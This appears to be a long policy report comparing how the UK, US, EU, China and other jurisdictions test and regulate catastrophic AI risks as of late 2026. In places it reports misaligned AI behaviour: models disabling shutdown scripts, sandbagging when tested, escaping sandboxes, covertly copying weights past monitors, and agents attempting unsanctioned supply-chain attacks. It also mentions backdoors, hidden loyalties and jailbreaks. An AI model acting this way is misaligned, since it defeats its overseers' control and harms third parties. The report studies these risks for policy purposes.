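Behavioural tests alone would easily miss a hidden loyalty in an AI model. Suppose the loyalty affects the model's behaviour only after a phrase that appears in one in a million random prompts. An auditor who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01).

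Auditors seem much better at finding a model's hidden aims when they have deeper access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The study used a single model, and nobody had worked very hard to conceal its aim, so a real plot might be harder to find. Still, the result suggests that a law requiring audits should guarantee access to the weights and training data.

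Another proposal is to require AI systems to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse orders to break important laws, as a human official should. A ruler who replaced people with AI would then still face some refusals. The EU Code takes a small step in this direction. Its list of risky tendencies in *AI Act Documents* includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. Signatories consider this as a possible source of systemic risk, but the Code doesn't require models to refuse unlawful orders.

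A law-following model would do little to stop a ruler who first changed the law or obtained emergency powers from a compliant parliament. Whoever decided how the model interprets disputed laws would also gain considerable power. The proposal works best when an order is plainly illegal, such as one to arrest judges or fire on a parliament.

Copies of one model would also tend to judge an order the same way. In the earlier example, 15 copies of a law-following model would be closer to one safeguard than to 15, because a flaw or hidden loyalty in one would be in all of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want companies to share access to their strongest systems with several parties, so that no small group has sole access.

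Most of these duties would fall on companies, and a defence exclusion could still remove them for military systems, where they matter most. Legislators could narrow the exclusion while keeping military details secret. For example, a law could require every military AI system to be audited for hidden loyalties and the results to be sent to a security-cleared committee that includes opposition members. The committee would need its own technical staff and the right to question the developer directly, because otherwise it could see only what the ministry chose to show it.

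## What public AI institutes test and what they can enforce

Most public AI institutes have the technical staff that an oversight committee for military AI would need, but no legal right to examine a developer's systems. The tables so far list them at level 2, for voluntary testing, but institutes at this level differ greatly in what they study and in what happens after a bad result.

### How to code a public body

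A coder needs four entries for each institute:

- **Mandate:** the risks that a dated official document tells the body to work on.
- **Published tests:** the risks on which it has released results or methods.
- **Access:** whether developers must hand over their models or choose to, and whether the body sees them before release.
- **Power:** what the body itself can order a developer to do.

An institute's mandate and its published tests need separate entries because ministers often describe an institute more narrowly than its staff do. In a letter of 24 February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the AI Security Institute's focus. These are all forms of misuse, so a coder who relied on that list would conclude that the institute had dropped loss of control. Ten weeks later,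 the institute published a research agenda that included a programme on loss of control. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also warned that risks might not come only from malicious actors.

An institute's entry on enforcement power should list only the powers the institute itself holds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, is part of the US Commerce Department, which used export law in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. That power belongs to the department, and attributing it to CAISI would misrepresent a testing centre as a regulator.

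### The UK institute's work on control and alignment

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department. According to its *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, dated 6 May 2025, describes how its staff study loss of control. They ask whether a model could get around the measures that restrain it, and whether it would tend to try. To answer the first question, they break a dangerous ability into smaller ones and build a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks. Their benchmark for self-replication has 50 such tasks. In one, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying a model's weights out without another model noticing, so the task also tests whether an AI system could steal weights.

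In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that success on the replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also said that models could deliberately underperform in an evaluation when prompted. The institute had no evidence at that time of models spontaneously replicating or deliberately underperforming.

The AI Security Institute does both alignment research, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, and control research, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if alignment fails. The institute's *Blog* records a study of monitors meant to catch sabotage by coding agents (December 2025), a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research (April 2026), and attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally (July 2026). The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant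 fund for outside researchers. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects. The institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the fund's subject as risks from "misaligned AI systems".

Work on loss of control is still less mature than work on the other risks. In a job advertisement from early 2026, the AI Security Institute described risk models for AI agents as "far less developed" than those for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and announced a new team to close the gap. On biology, the institute reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The institute has also run many tests on cyberattacks, most recently of OpenAI's Astra models in December.

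No title in the blog's list up to October 2026 mentions concentration of power. The closest is an October 2025 study, conducted with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, of backdoors planted by poisoning a model's training data. The researchers concluded that such attacks may be easier than previously believed. Someone could use the same technique to give a model a hidden loyalty.

### The American agreements

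On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

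This access is very good in some ways. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can see what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could get from it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons that they could not share with a company.

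The risks CAISI tests for are harder to establish, because NIST's announcement refers to national security risks without listing them. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that builds biological threat evaluations, mentions an award from CAISI for this work, which is indirect evidence that CAISI tests for biological weapons risks. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint cyberattack assessment of Kimi K3, which they found trailed the leading closed American models. Some of the 40 evaluations may have covered loss of control, but outsiders can't tell, so that entry is a question mark.

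CAISI can't order a developer to do anything under these agreements. NIST gives "voluntary product improvements" as one of their purposes.

### The EU's contractors and its powers

The EU's AI Office has bought much of its expertise from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots, five of which concern particular risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks".

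METR, a non-profit evaluator, is one of the contractors on loss of control. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission awarded the contracts in late 2025, and that EquiStamp, which stress-tests AI systems, and the research group Epoch AI also won work on the subject. The contractors will build tools to help officials judge how the risk is changing. METR describes its part as supporting the office's "approach and technical methods for assessing loss of control risks". This role is to advise on measurement and does not give METR authority to inspect companies.

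A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI will supply the EU with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio is a member, so the same organisation has written biological tests for both the EU and the US government. METR has a partnership with the UK institute and receives funding from it. Because there are so few suppliers, two governments that reach the same finding may have used much the same test.

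The table gives the best dated evidence for each risk, with question marks used as before.

| Risk | UK institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Studies of biological models, October 2026 | Award to SecureBio, before February 2026 | FAR.AI consortium's contract, by February 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Test of the Astra models, December 2026 | Joint test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | A lot in the 2025 tender |
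| Loss of control | Trends report, December 2025 | ? | METR's contract, late 2025 |
| Theft of weights | Test of covert copying, in the agenda of May 2025 | ? | ? |
| Concentration of power | ? (related study of backdoors, October 2025) | ? | ? |

The table lists contracts for the EU and mostly results for the UK. Schwab and colleagues note that the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. The Commission's own testing is therefore still some way behind the UK's.

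Its legal powers are far ahead of anyone else's. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, supplies the detail. If the office suspected that a model on the market could help build a weapon, it could proceed as follows:

1. It demands access by a set deadline. This can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have.
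2. It tells the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires this.
3. If the danger is urgent and there appears to be an infringement, it orders interim measures, which can include keeping the model off the market.
4. It opens formal proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply.
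5. It imposes a fine, unless the reply changes its mind.

The third step lets the office keep models off the European market, contrary to what the lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex. The office can take this step only if there is a prima facie infringement as well as a dangerous model. A company that had properly assessed the danger and added reasonable safeguards could argue that there was no infringement.

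The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the EU AI Office's technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Staffing limits what the office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

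Independent experts can carry out evaluations for the office, but the regulation requires the office to consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for METR, which accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. It is unclear whether such an arrangement would disqualify an evaluator, and few other evaluators have METR's experience.

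### Institutes in other countries

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only one, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. The other ten are in the UK, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. The study records each body's formal powers but doesn't assess whether it has the people or money to use them.

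In Japan and Canada, as in the UK, the state does the testing and developers take part by agreement. Japan also has leverage over companies that sell to the government, because they must pass its checks. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed compared Japanese AI guidance to the country's screening of telecoms suppliers, where the guidance named no company but everyone understood which one it meant. Canada is at an earlier stage. Its National Research Council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models, and an expert there said the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

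Singapore mainly publishes methods that others can use. Its AI Verify toolkit is one of the few government toolkits that list specific technical attacks, and a 2023 strategy commits the state to testing frontier models itself. India has an institute and guidelines, but its proposals for adversarial testing and independent audits in finance remain a committee's recommendations. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with the UK's. South Korea's Framework Act contains a binding duty on evaluation, but the country's institute has no enforcement power.

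China has a network instead of a single institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in dealings with foreign institutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, not the association, regulates developers, and its checks on public chatbots before release focus on the content they produce.

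| Body | Access to closed models | Its own power after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compulsory | Demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, fine the company |
| UK, Japan, Canada | By agreement | None |
| US (CAISI) | By agreement | None under the agreements |
| Singapore, South Korea, India, Australia | ? | None |
| China's network | ? | None |

Bans on particular uses or abilities of AI have even less supervision. Schwab and colleagues counted nine dedicated AI regulators, including the AI Office and several of the institutes, and no text assigns any of them to monitor a prohibition. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 56% don't specify who would detect a breach. Of the rest, only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name a monitor other than the company or agency subject to the ban.

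### Does testing count as coverage?

An institute can start work on a danger before anyone can define it well enough for a statute. The UK institute announced in August 2024 that it would draft safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for loss of control. California's SB 53, the first American law to name that risk, came 13 months later. A legislature that wants to set a threshold for self-replication will also need measurements like the institute's, because there is no other obvious way to choose the threshold.

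Voluntary access can also begin earlier than compulsory access. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers a model before it goes on the market. If it doesn't, the only body that can compel access may have to wait until the model is on the market.

There is also good evidence that developers act on what institutes find. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured its safeguards after the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats them across many requests. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise a success,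 and both concern faults that a company would want to fix anyway. They are weaker evidence of how developers respond when the remedy is expensive, such as retraining a model or holding back a release.

In September 2026, the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. No British law required OpenAI to respond. A company that dislikes such a report can also decline to submit its next model. This is mainly a problem for testing closed models, since an institute can download open ones without asking. In 2026, the UK institute compared the two kinds and found that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the most capable closed models on cyber tasks.

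Evaluators can get too little time with a model even when a company grants access. Private evaluators such as METR told researchers that they get days rather than weeks, according to a survey of the field that Schwab and colleagues cite. Testing also carries risks. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute's nineteen unsanctioned agent actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, or about 8%. The agents were based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute identified no resulting harm and has since tightened its security.

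Testing is therefore best counted as limited coverage. It informs a government of a danger, but protects the public only if someone who knows the results can act on them and does. A coder can record this by keeping testing bodies at level 2 and noting who receives their results and what the recipient may order.

Whether governments appear to neglect misalignment depends largely on whether we count tests and research or only duties on developers. If tests and research count, the UK does more about misalignment than any American state, since no state's laws mention it. If only duties count, the UK does nothing about misalignment and nothing specific to AI about biological weapons. Under either measure, the UK's record is poor evidence that governments prioritize misuse.

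After an AI security incident, the UK House of Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended them in August but didn't rule out legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

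With such powers, the government might lose some of its present access. Companies now let the institute attack their internal monitors, and they may be less willing to show weaknesses to an official who can punish them. A regulator separate from the institute would reduce that problem only if the institute could withhold some findings from it, and the regulator might then not learn of the most serious ones.

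## The country-by-country table and what it shows

Few governments outside the United States and Europe have binding rules for developers of frontier models, but several describe catastrophic risks in official guidance. China's guidance is the most detailed.

### China: broad guidance and narrow binding rules

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released it on 14 September, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice. Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025.

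The law scholar Wen Yuheng described the changes in a state television interview, which 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces. The first version covered flaws in the technology and risks in its use. The second added wider effects in areas such as employment and ethics. The third concentrates on AI agents, because their actions online can now cause harm in the physical world.

On loss of control, the new version warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, conceal its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed example cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or deliberately underperformed once they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of an isolated environment into real systems, which closely resembles the incidents that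 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. The framework lists insufficient alignment during training among the reasons that safeguards fail. Of the other regimes compared here, only the EU names misalignment in this way.

The framework covers AI-assisted and autonomous cyberattacks separately. It warns that people with little skill can now launch complex attacks by giving orders in plain language, and that an agent with a legitimate task may attack another system without being told to. It lists theft of model weights among the dangers of insecure chips and computing networks. It notes that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy.

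The framework has covered weapons since its 2024 version, which warned that AI could help non-experts make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the 2025 version significantly developed its coverage of risks, including CBRN misuse and labour-market effects. China Daily reports that the text lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, because broad training data may contain basic information about them.

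None of this is mandatory, but Wen says regulators can measure a company against the framework, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not rushed to add binding law since its rules on generative AI, and it keeps its influence through the committee's yearly updates. The generative AI rules, in force since 2023, mainly govern what chatbots tell the public, and the 2025 labelling rules cover synthetic content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 mentions AI for the first time, but it commits the state to monitor risks and gives developers no specific duty. The committee's ethics guideline of May 2026 also creates no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*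 (2026).

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The framework supports that as a description of what officials write. The evidence about what they test points more towards present harms:

- A state-led safety benchmark announced in July addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), as Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports.
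- Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safeguards. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carries the remark.
- A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

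The same think tank tested coding models for misuse in hacking and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards. Chinese institutions therefore do some work on catastrophic risks, but the framework covers far more risks than the published tests do.

### Japan, India, Brazil and the Emirates

Schwab and colleagues found five instruments in Japan, four of them guidance and one a strategy, with 25 provisions in total and none in binding law. Japanese prohibitions mostly prescribe precautions, so a company that takes them has complied even if the harm still occurs. The rules on risk assessment don't require companies to share the results with an authority. These rules are formally weak, but Japanese companies tend to obey ministry guidance anyway.

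India has nine instruments and 20 provisions, but only one instrument is binding, a set of rules from February 2026 that governs online platforms and not model developers. India's computer emergency team includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report within six hours, but this duty doesn't apply to developers either. The 2025 AI Governance Guidelines address loss of control by calling for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action.

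India also plans a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for reporting. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that omitted penalties on purpose. India scores lower on the five-level scale because of this, which may be unfair, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet about a failure that nobody else has noticed.

Brazil is nearly the reverse of Japan. It has 18 binding provisions, the most of any jurisdiction in the study after the EU's 26. They concern election material, crime and the courts' own use of AI. A 2025 resolution requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and a 2026 electoral rule applies to anyone who distributes synthetic campaign material. None of the binding risk-assessment duties applies to the company that built the model. The general AI bill would change that but has not passed.

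The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions, including 19 prohibitions. Ten of the prohibitions forbid a capability and not just a use, the most of any jurisdiction in the study. Some of the best-known examples are in the ethics principles of December 2022, which are non-binding. The study found only two binding provisions in the country, both data protection rules in a Dubai financial free zone. The Emirati central bank's guidance on AI is more effective than its non-binding status suggests, because a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. The country does not require anyone to report a serious AI incident.

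The UAE's coverage could strengthen quickly, because two public bodies created for AI already hold enforcement powers. One of them was set up only in June 2026.

### Twelve rows and five risks

Each cell gives the level on the five-level scale and the provision that decides it. The levels follow the named rule, which requires a text to mention the risk. If the functional rule gives a different level, it appears in brackets. A question mark means that no completed search has settled the entry.

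| Regime | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Theft of weights | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4: expert-level help with a weapon | 4 for autonomous attacks, 1 for assisted ones | 4: evading the control of developer or user | 4: framework must describe security of weights | 0 |
| New York and Illinois | 4 from January 2027: California's wording | As California, from January 2027 | 4 from January 2027: California's wording | 4 from January 2027: required security measures | 0 |
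| US federal government | 2 at most: testing agreements | 2: executive order of June 2026 | 1 at most: AI Action Plan | 1: AI Action Plan | ? |
| EU | 3: Code (4: Article 55) | 3: Code (4: Article 55) | 3: Code (4: Article 55) | 4: Article 55 | Weak 3: an example in the Code |
| UK | 2: institute's studies | 2: institute's tests | 2: institute's tests and control research | 2: institute's test of covert copying | 2: competition authority, market power only |
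| China | 3 at most: Framework 2.0 | 3 at most: Framework 3.0 | 3 at most: Framework 3.0 | 3 at most: Framework 3.0 | ? |
| South Korea | 0 (3 or 4: general duty to manage risk) | 0 (3 or 4, likewise) | 0 (3 or 4, less clearly) | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 3 at most: voluntary AI Verify framework | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Japan | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| India | ? | 1: guidance on AI-assisted exploitation | 3 at most: human approval of critical actions | ? | ? |
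| Brazil | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| United Arab Emirates | ? | ? | 3 at most: ethics documents | ? | ? |

Completing the search could change many of the question marks in the last five rows to 3s. It would probably not change any to 4s, because none of these five countries has a binding, economy-wide duty like the European or Korean ones.

China's power concentration cell stays open for a different reason. Framework 3.0 criticizes certain countries for using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software. This criticism concerns rivalry between states and barely addresses the risk of a small group inside one state gaining unchecked power.

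India's cyber entry is rated Level 1, which fits it badly. Level 1 is for texts that require no action from anyone, but India requires organisations to report cyberattacks. It is rated this way because the scale counts only duties on developers.

### Three ways to count the same cells

The three American states count once here, because two of them copied the third. Entries marked "at most" count at their highest possible level.

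| What counts as coverage | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Theft of weights | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention or more (levels 1 to 4) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| A duty on developers (3 or 4) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| An enforceable duty (4), risk named | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| An enforceable duty (4), functional reading | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 0 or 1 |

Loss of control comes first on the two loosest counts. On the third count, theft of model weights rises from fourth place to first, because Article 55 itself requires cybersecurity for the model but leaves the other risks to the Code. The functional reading removes most of the differences. Concentration of power comes last on every count. Counting the three states separately would add two to every column except the last and leave the order unchanged.

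The lead for loss of control is fragile. In the second row, it depends on Indian and Emirati documents that bind no developer. Without those two, weapons would lead four to three, and without Singapore's voluntary framework as well, the two risks would tie. The question marks could also change the count, since four regimes have one for weapons and three have one for loss of control.

Still, the table gives little support to the claim that governments put misuse first. Weapons come out clearly ahead only if a coder discounts the non-binding documents on loss of control but keeps the ones on weapons. Cyberattacks support the claim even less. California's enforceable duty covers attacks by an unsupervised model, so under the named rule no regime in the table has an enforceable duty on developers that covers attacks by people with a model's help.

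The claim is stronger if older laws are counted, because laws against weapons and hacking long predate AI regulation. It is also stronger if "misalignment" means only the cause. The Code and the Chinese framework both name it, but neither is binding.

### How often the twenty jurisdictions name each risk

The table above treats each regime as one unit. Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions, so their work lets us check the result against different material. Their figures for provisions on risk assessment follow.

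| Risk named | Provisions |
|---|---|
| General or cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber | 21 |
| Democracy and societal manipulation | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| CBRN | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

A provision that mentions three dangers counts in three rows, so the seven figures sum to 113 even though there were only about 63 provisions. (Public authorities bear 29 of the duties, which is 46% of the total according to the study, so the total is about 63.) This overlap partly explains the tie between loss of control and CBRN, since both totals include five pre-release provisions from the EU that are probably the same five passages.

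The figures also show how often texts name a risk, but not how strongly it is governed. A British recommendation adds as much to a row as a binding European duty. The UK names more kinds of risk than any jurisdiction outside the EU's framework, but only in recommendations, and only where the state does the monitoring itself. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority, so in most cases a company could identify a serious danger without telling anyone.

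Even with these limits, the tie between CBRN and loss of control counts against the claim about misuse, because the researchers searched for both with equal care. The count for cyber is higher but less comparable, because they gave cyber no such special treatment.

The study's 127 prohibitions divide by what they forbid:

- 90 forbid a use, such as scraping images of faces from the internet;
- 24 forbid a capability, such as self-replication;
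- 13 forbid an outcome, whatever the design or intent behind it.

About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities (roughly five bans). This matters for catastrophic risks because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it. No prohibition in the study sets a capability threshold, so a developer couldn't tell how much ability to self-replicate a ban allows.

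Loss of control again ranks ahead of misuse in the most severe areas, accounting for more than half of the few prohibitions. The United Arab Emirates wrote about three quarters of those, and the rest are too few to support a general conclusion about what governments fear. The study found only one ban on CBRN, which is less surprising given that making such weapons is already illegal almost everywhere.

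### Present harms and the complaint from the other side

People who claim that governments prioritise misuse risks usually claim that they also prioritise present harms, and the evidence for this second claim is stronger. Provisions on fundamental rights outnumber those on loss of control by almost two to one. In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

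Existing prohibitions show the same pattern when compared with campaigners' demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement on AI bans, identifies six areas of agreement, including loss of control, CBRN and offensive cyber capability. Schwab and colleagues could match only 43% of existing prohibitions to those areas. The share rises to 54% with a longer list from an expert meeting, the Athens Roundtable, which adds human rights and justice. Much of the difference comes from the EU's bans on certain kinds of biometric surveillance, which are the largest group of binding AI prohibitions in the study and fall outside the campaign's six areas.

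Yet some European legislators have complained of the opposite bias. In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament and the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission about the draft Code of Practice. The draft required companies to assess dangers such as CBRN weapons and loss of control, but let them choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators said they had never intended this.

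In their legal argument, the negotiators distinguished between which models carry systemic risk and which risks the providers of those models must assess. Under the Act, whether a model carries systemic risk depends on its capabilities or reach. The negotiators argued that providers of such models must then assess every risk in the Act's definition, which includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. They accused the drafters of confusing the two questions and using the test for dangerous models to shorten the list of risks. They also argued that a code can't narrow a law that the legislature has adopted, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

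The drafters had some basis for their narrower list, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can. This reasoning is weaker for risks to democracy. The letter described a hypothetical provider of a very widely used model adopting extreme political positions or helping someone interfere in an election, and the damage would depend on the model's reach.

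The final Code, published four months later, did not give the negotiators what they wanted. Harmful manipulation is a compulsory category, which covers part of the concern about democracy, but companies can still drop other risks to rights and democratic processes after a first analysis.

The complaint and the common claim can both be right, because they concern different parts of the law. Rules on the use of AI mostly address present harms in surveillance, hiring, courts and elections, and they usually bind the organisation that deploys the system. Rules on building the most capable models mostly address catastrophes. In the EU, a company that sells both a frontier model and a recruitment tool based on it would address the risk of biological weapons under one set of rules and discrimination under another.

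This division leaves out the case that worried the negotiators most, in which a provider trains a political slant into a model that hundreds of millions of people consult. The fault would be in the model itself, so rules for the companies that deploy it would come too late. The Code would require the provider to assess the slant if it amounted to harmful manipulation. Otherwise, the provider would be the first to decide whether the slant was a systemic risk.

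## How far governments dropped the language of safety after 2024

The table of regimes describes December 2026, so it can't show whether governments cover these dangers better or worse than two years earlier. Many people assume that coverage has shrunk. CSIS says AI safety "has faded to the background" of American and international policy language, and its main examples are new names for two institutes and two summits. These new names don't show that coverage has shrunk, because a government can rename an institute without changing its tests. It can also dismiss the testers and keep "safety" in the name.

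### Telling a change of words from a change of coverage

A before-and-after comparison needs to cover names, stated priorities, legal duties, budgets and tests. Politicians can change names and stated priorities with a press release, but duties, budgets and tests take longer to change and are closer to what the five-level scale measures as coverage.

Word counts alone don't show how far governments dropped the language of safety. CSIS counts 55 uses of "security" in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, but there is no matching count from before 2025, and many of the plan's security recommendations concern the government's own computer systems. A useful count would compare similar documents from both periods and adjust for length. If a 10,000-word strategy from 2023 and its 20,000-word successor each used "safety" 40 times, the rate would have halved, from 4 to 2 per 1,000 words. Someone would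 then have to read the passages to see whether the successor used "security" in place of "safety" for the same duties.

### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that named misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers issued a more specific statement, which described models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Leading companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to write safety frameworks and protect unreleased model weights.

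The next host, France, called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Paris statement focused on access, inclusion and sustainability. The US and the UK didn't sign it, and the British government complained that it contained too little on national security.

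Governments therefore stopped covering biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control in a prominent joint statement. This is a small loss on the five-level scale, because the declarations were not binding and scored 1. Coverage of concentration of power increased slightly, since the Paris statement mentioned avoiding market concentration, which is only the economic part of that risk. The Seoul commitments on frameworks and weights outlasted the change of theme, and legislators later turned much of their content into law.

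### New names for the institutes

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it added a team on criminal misuse. The institute stopped covering discrimination but still covers biological misuse and cyberattacks. It also continued its research on loss of control and published its tests of self-replication after the renaming. The £100 million the government gave the institute's predecessor in 2023 was start-up money, so it can't be compared directly with the present £66 million a year.

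In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks", and asked the centre to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in foreign models. The announcement didn't mention loss of control.

The centre's published tests moved in the same direction. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They covered biology, hacking, and the models' ability to do software and AI development, which matters for loss of control because a model that can do AI research could help build its own successors. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that focused on performance, security flaws and censorship.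 The centre clearly still worked on cyberattacks and biological misuse, but loss of control no longer appeared in its public account of its work. It may still test for loss of control in private.

The two institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". The network never had power over developers, and its members still compare testing methods, so the renaming alone did not reduce coverage of any of the five risks.

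### The federal shift of 2025

The largest loss came from the repeal of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very large models. The order's definition of a dangerous model listed three abilities: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report the results of safety tests and describe how they protected their models' weights. The order therefore attached a federal duty to four of the five risks almost two years before California's SB 53.

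President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty was still incomplete, because the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. The order also only required companies to report, and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

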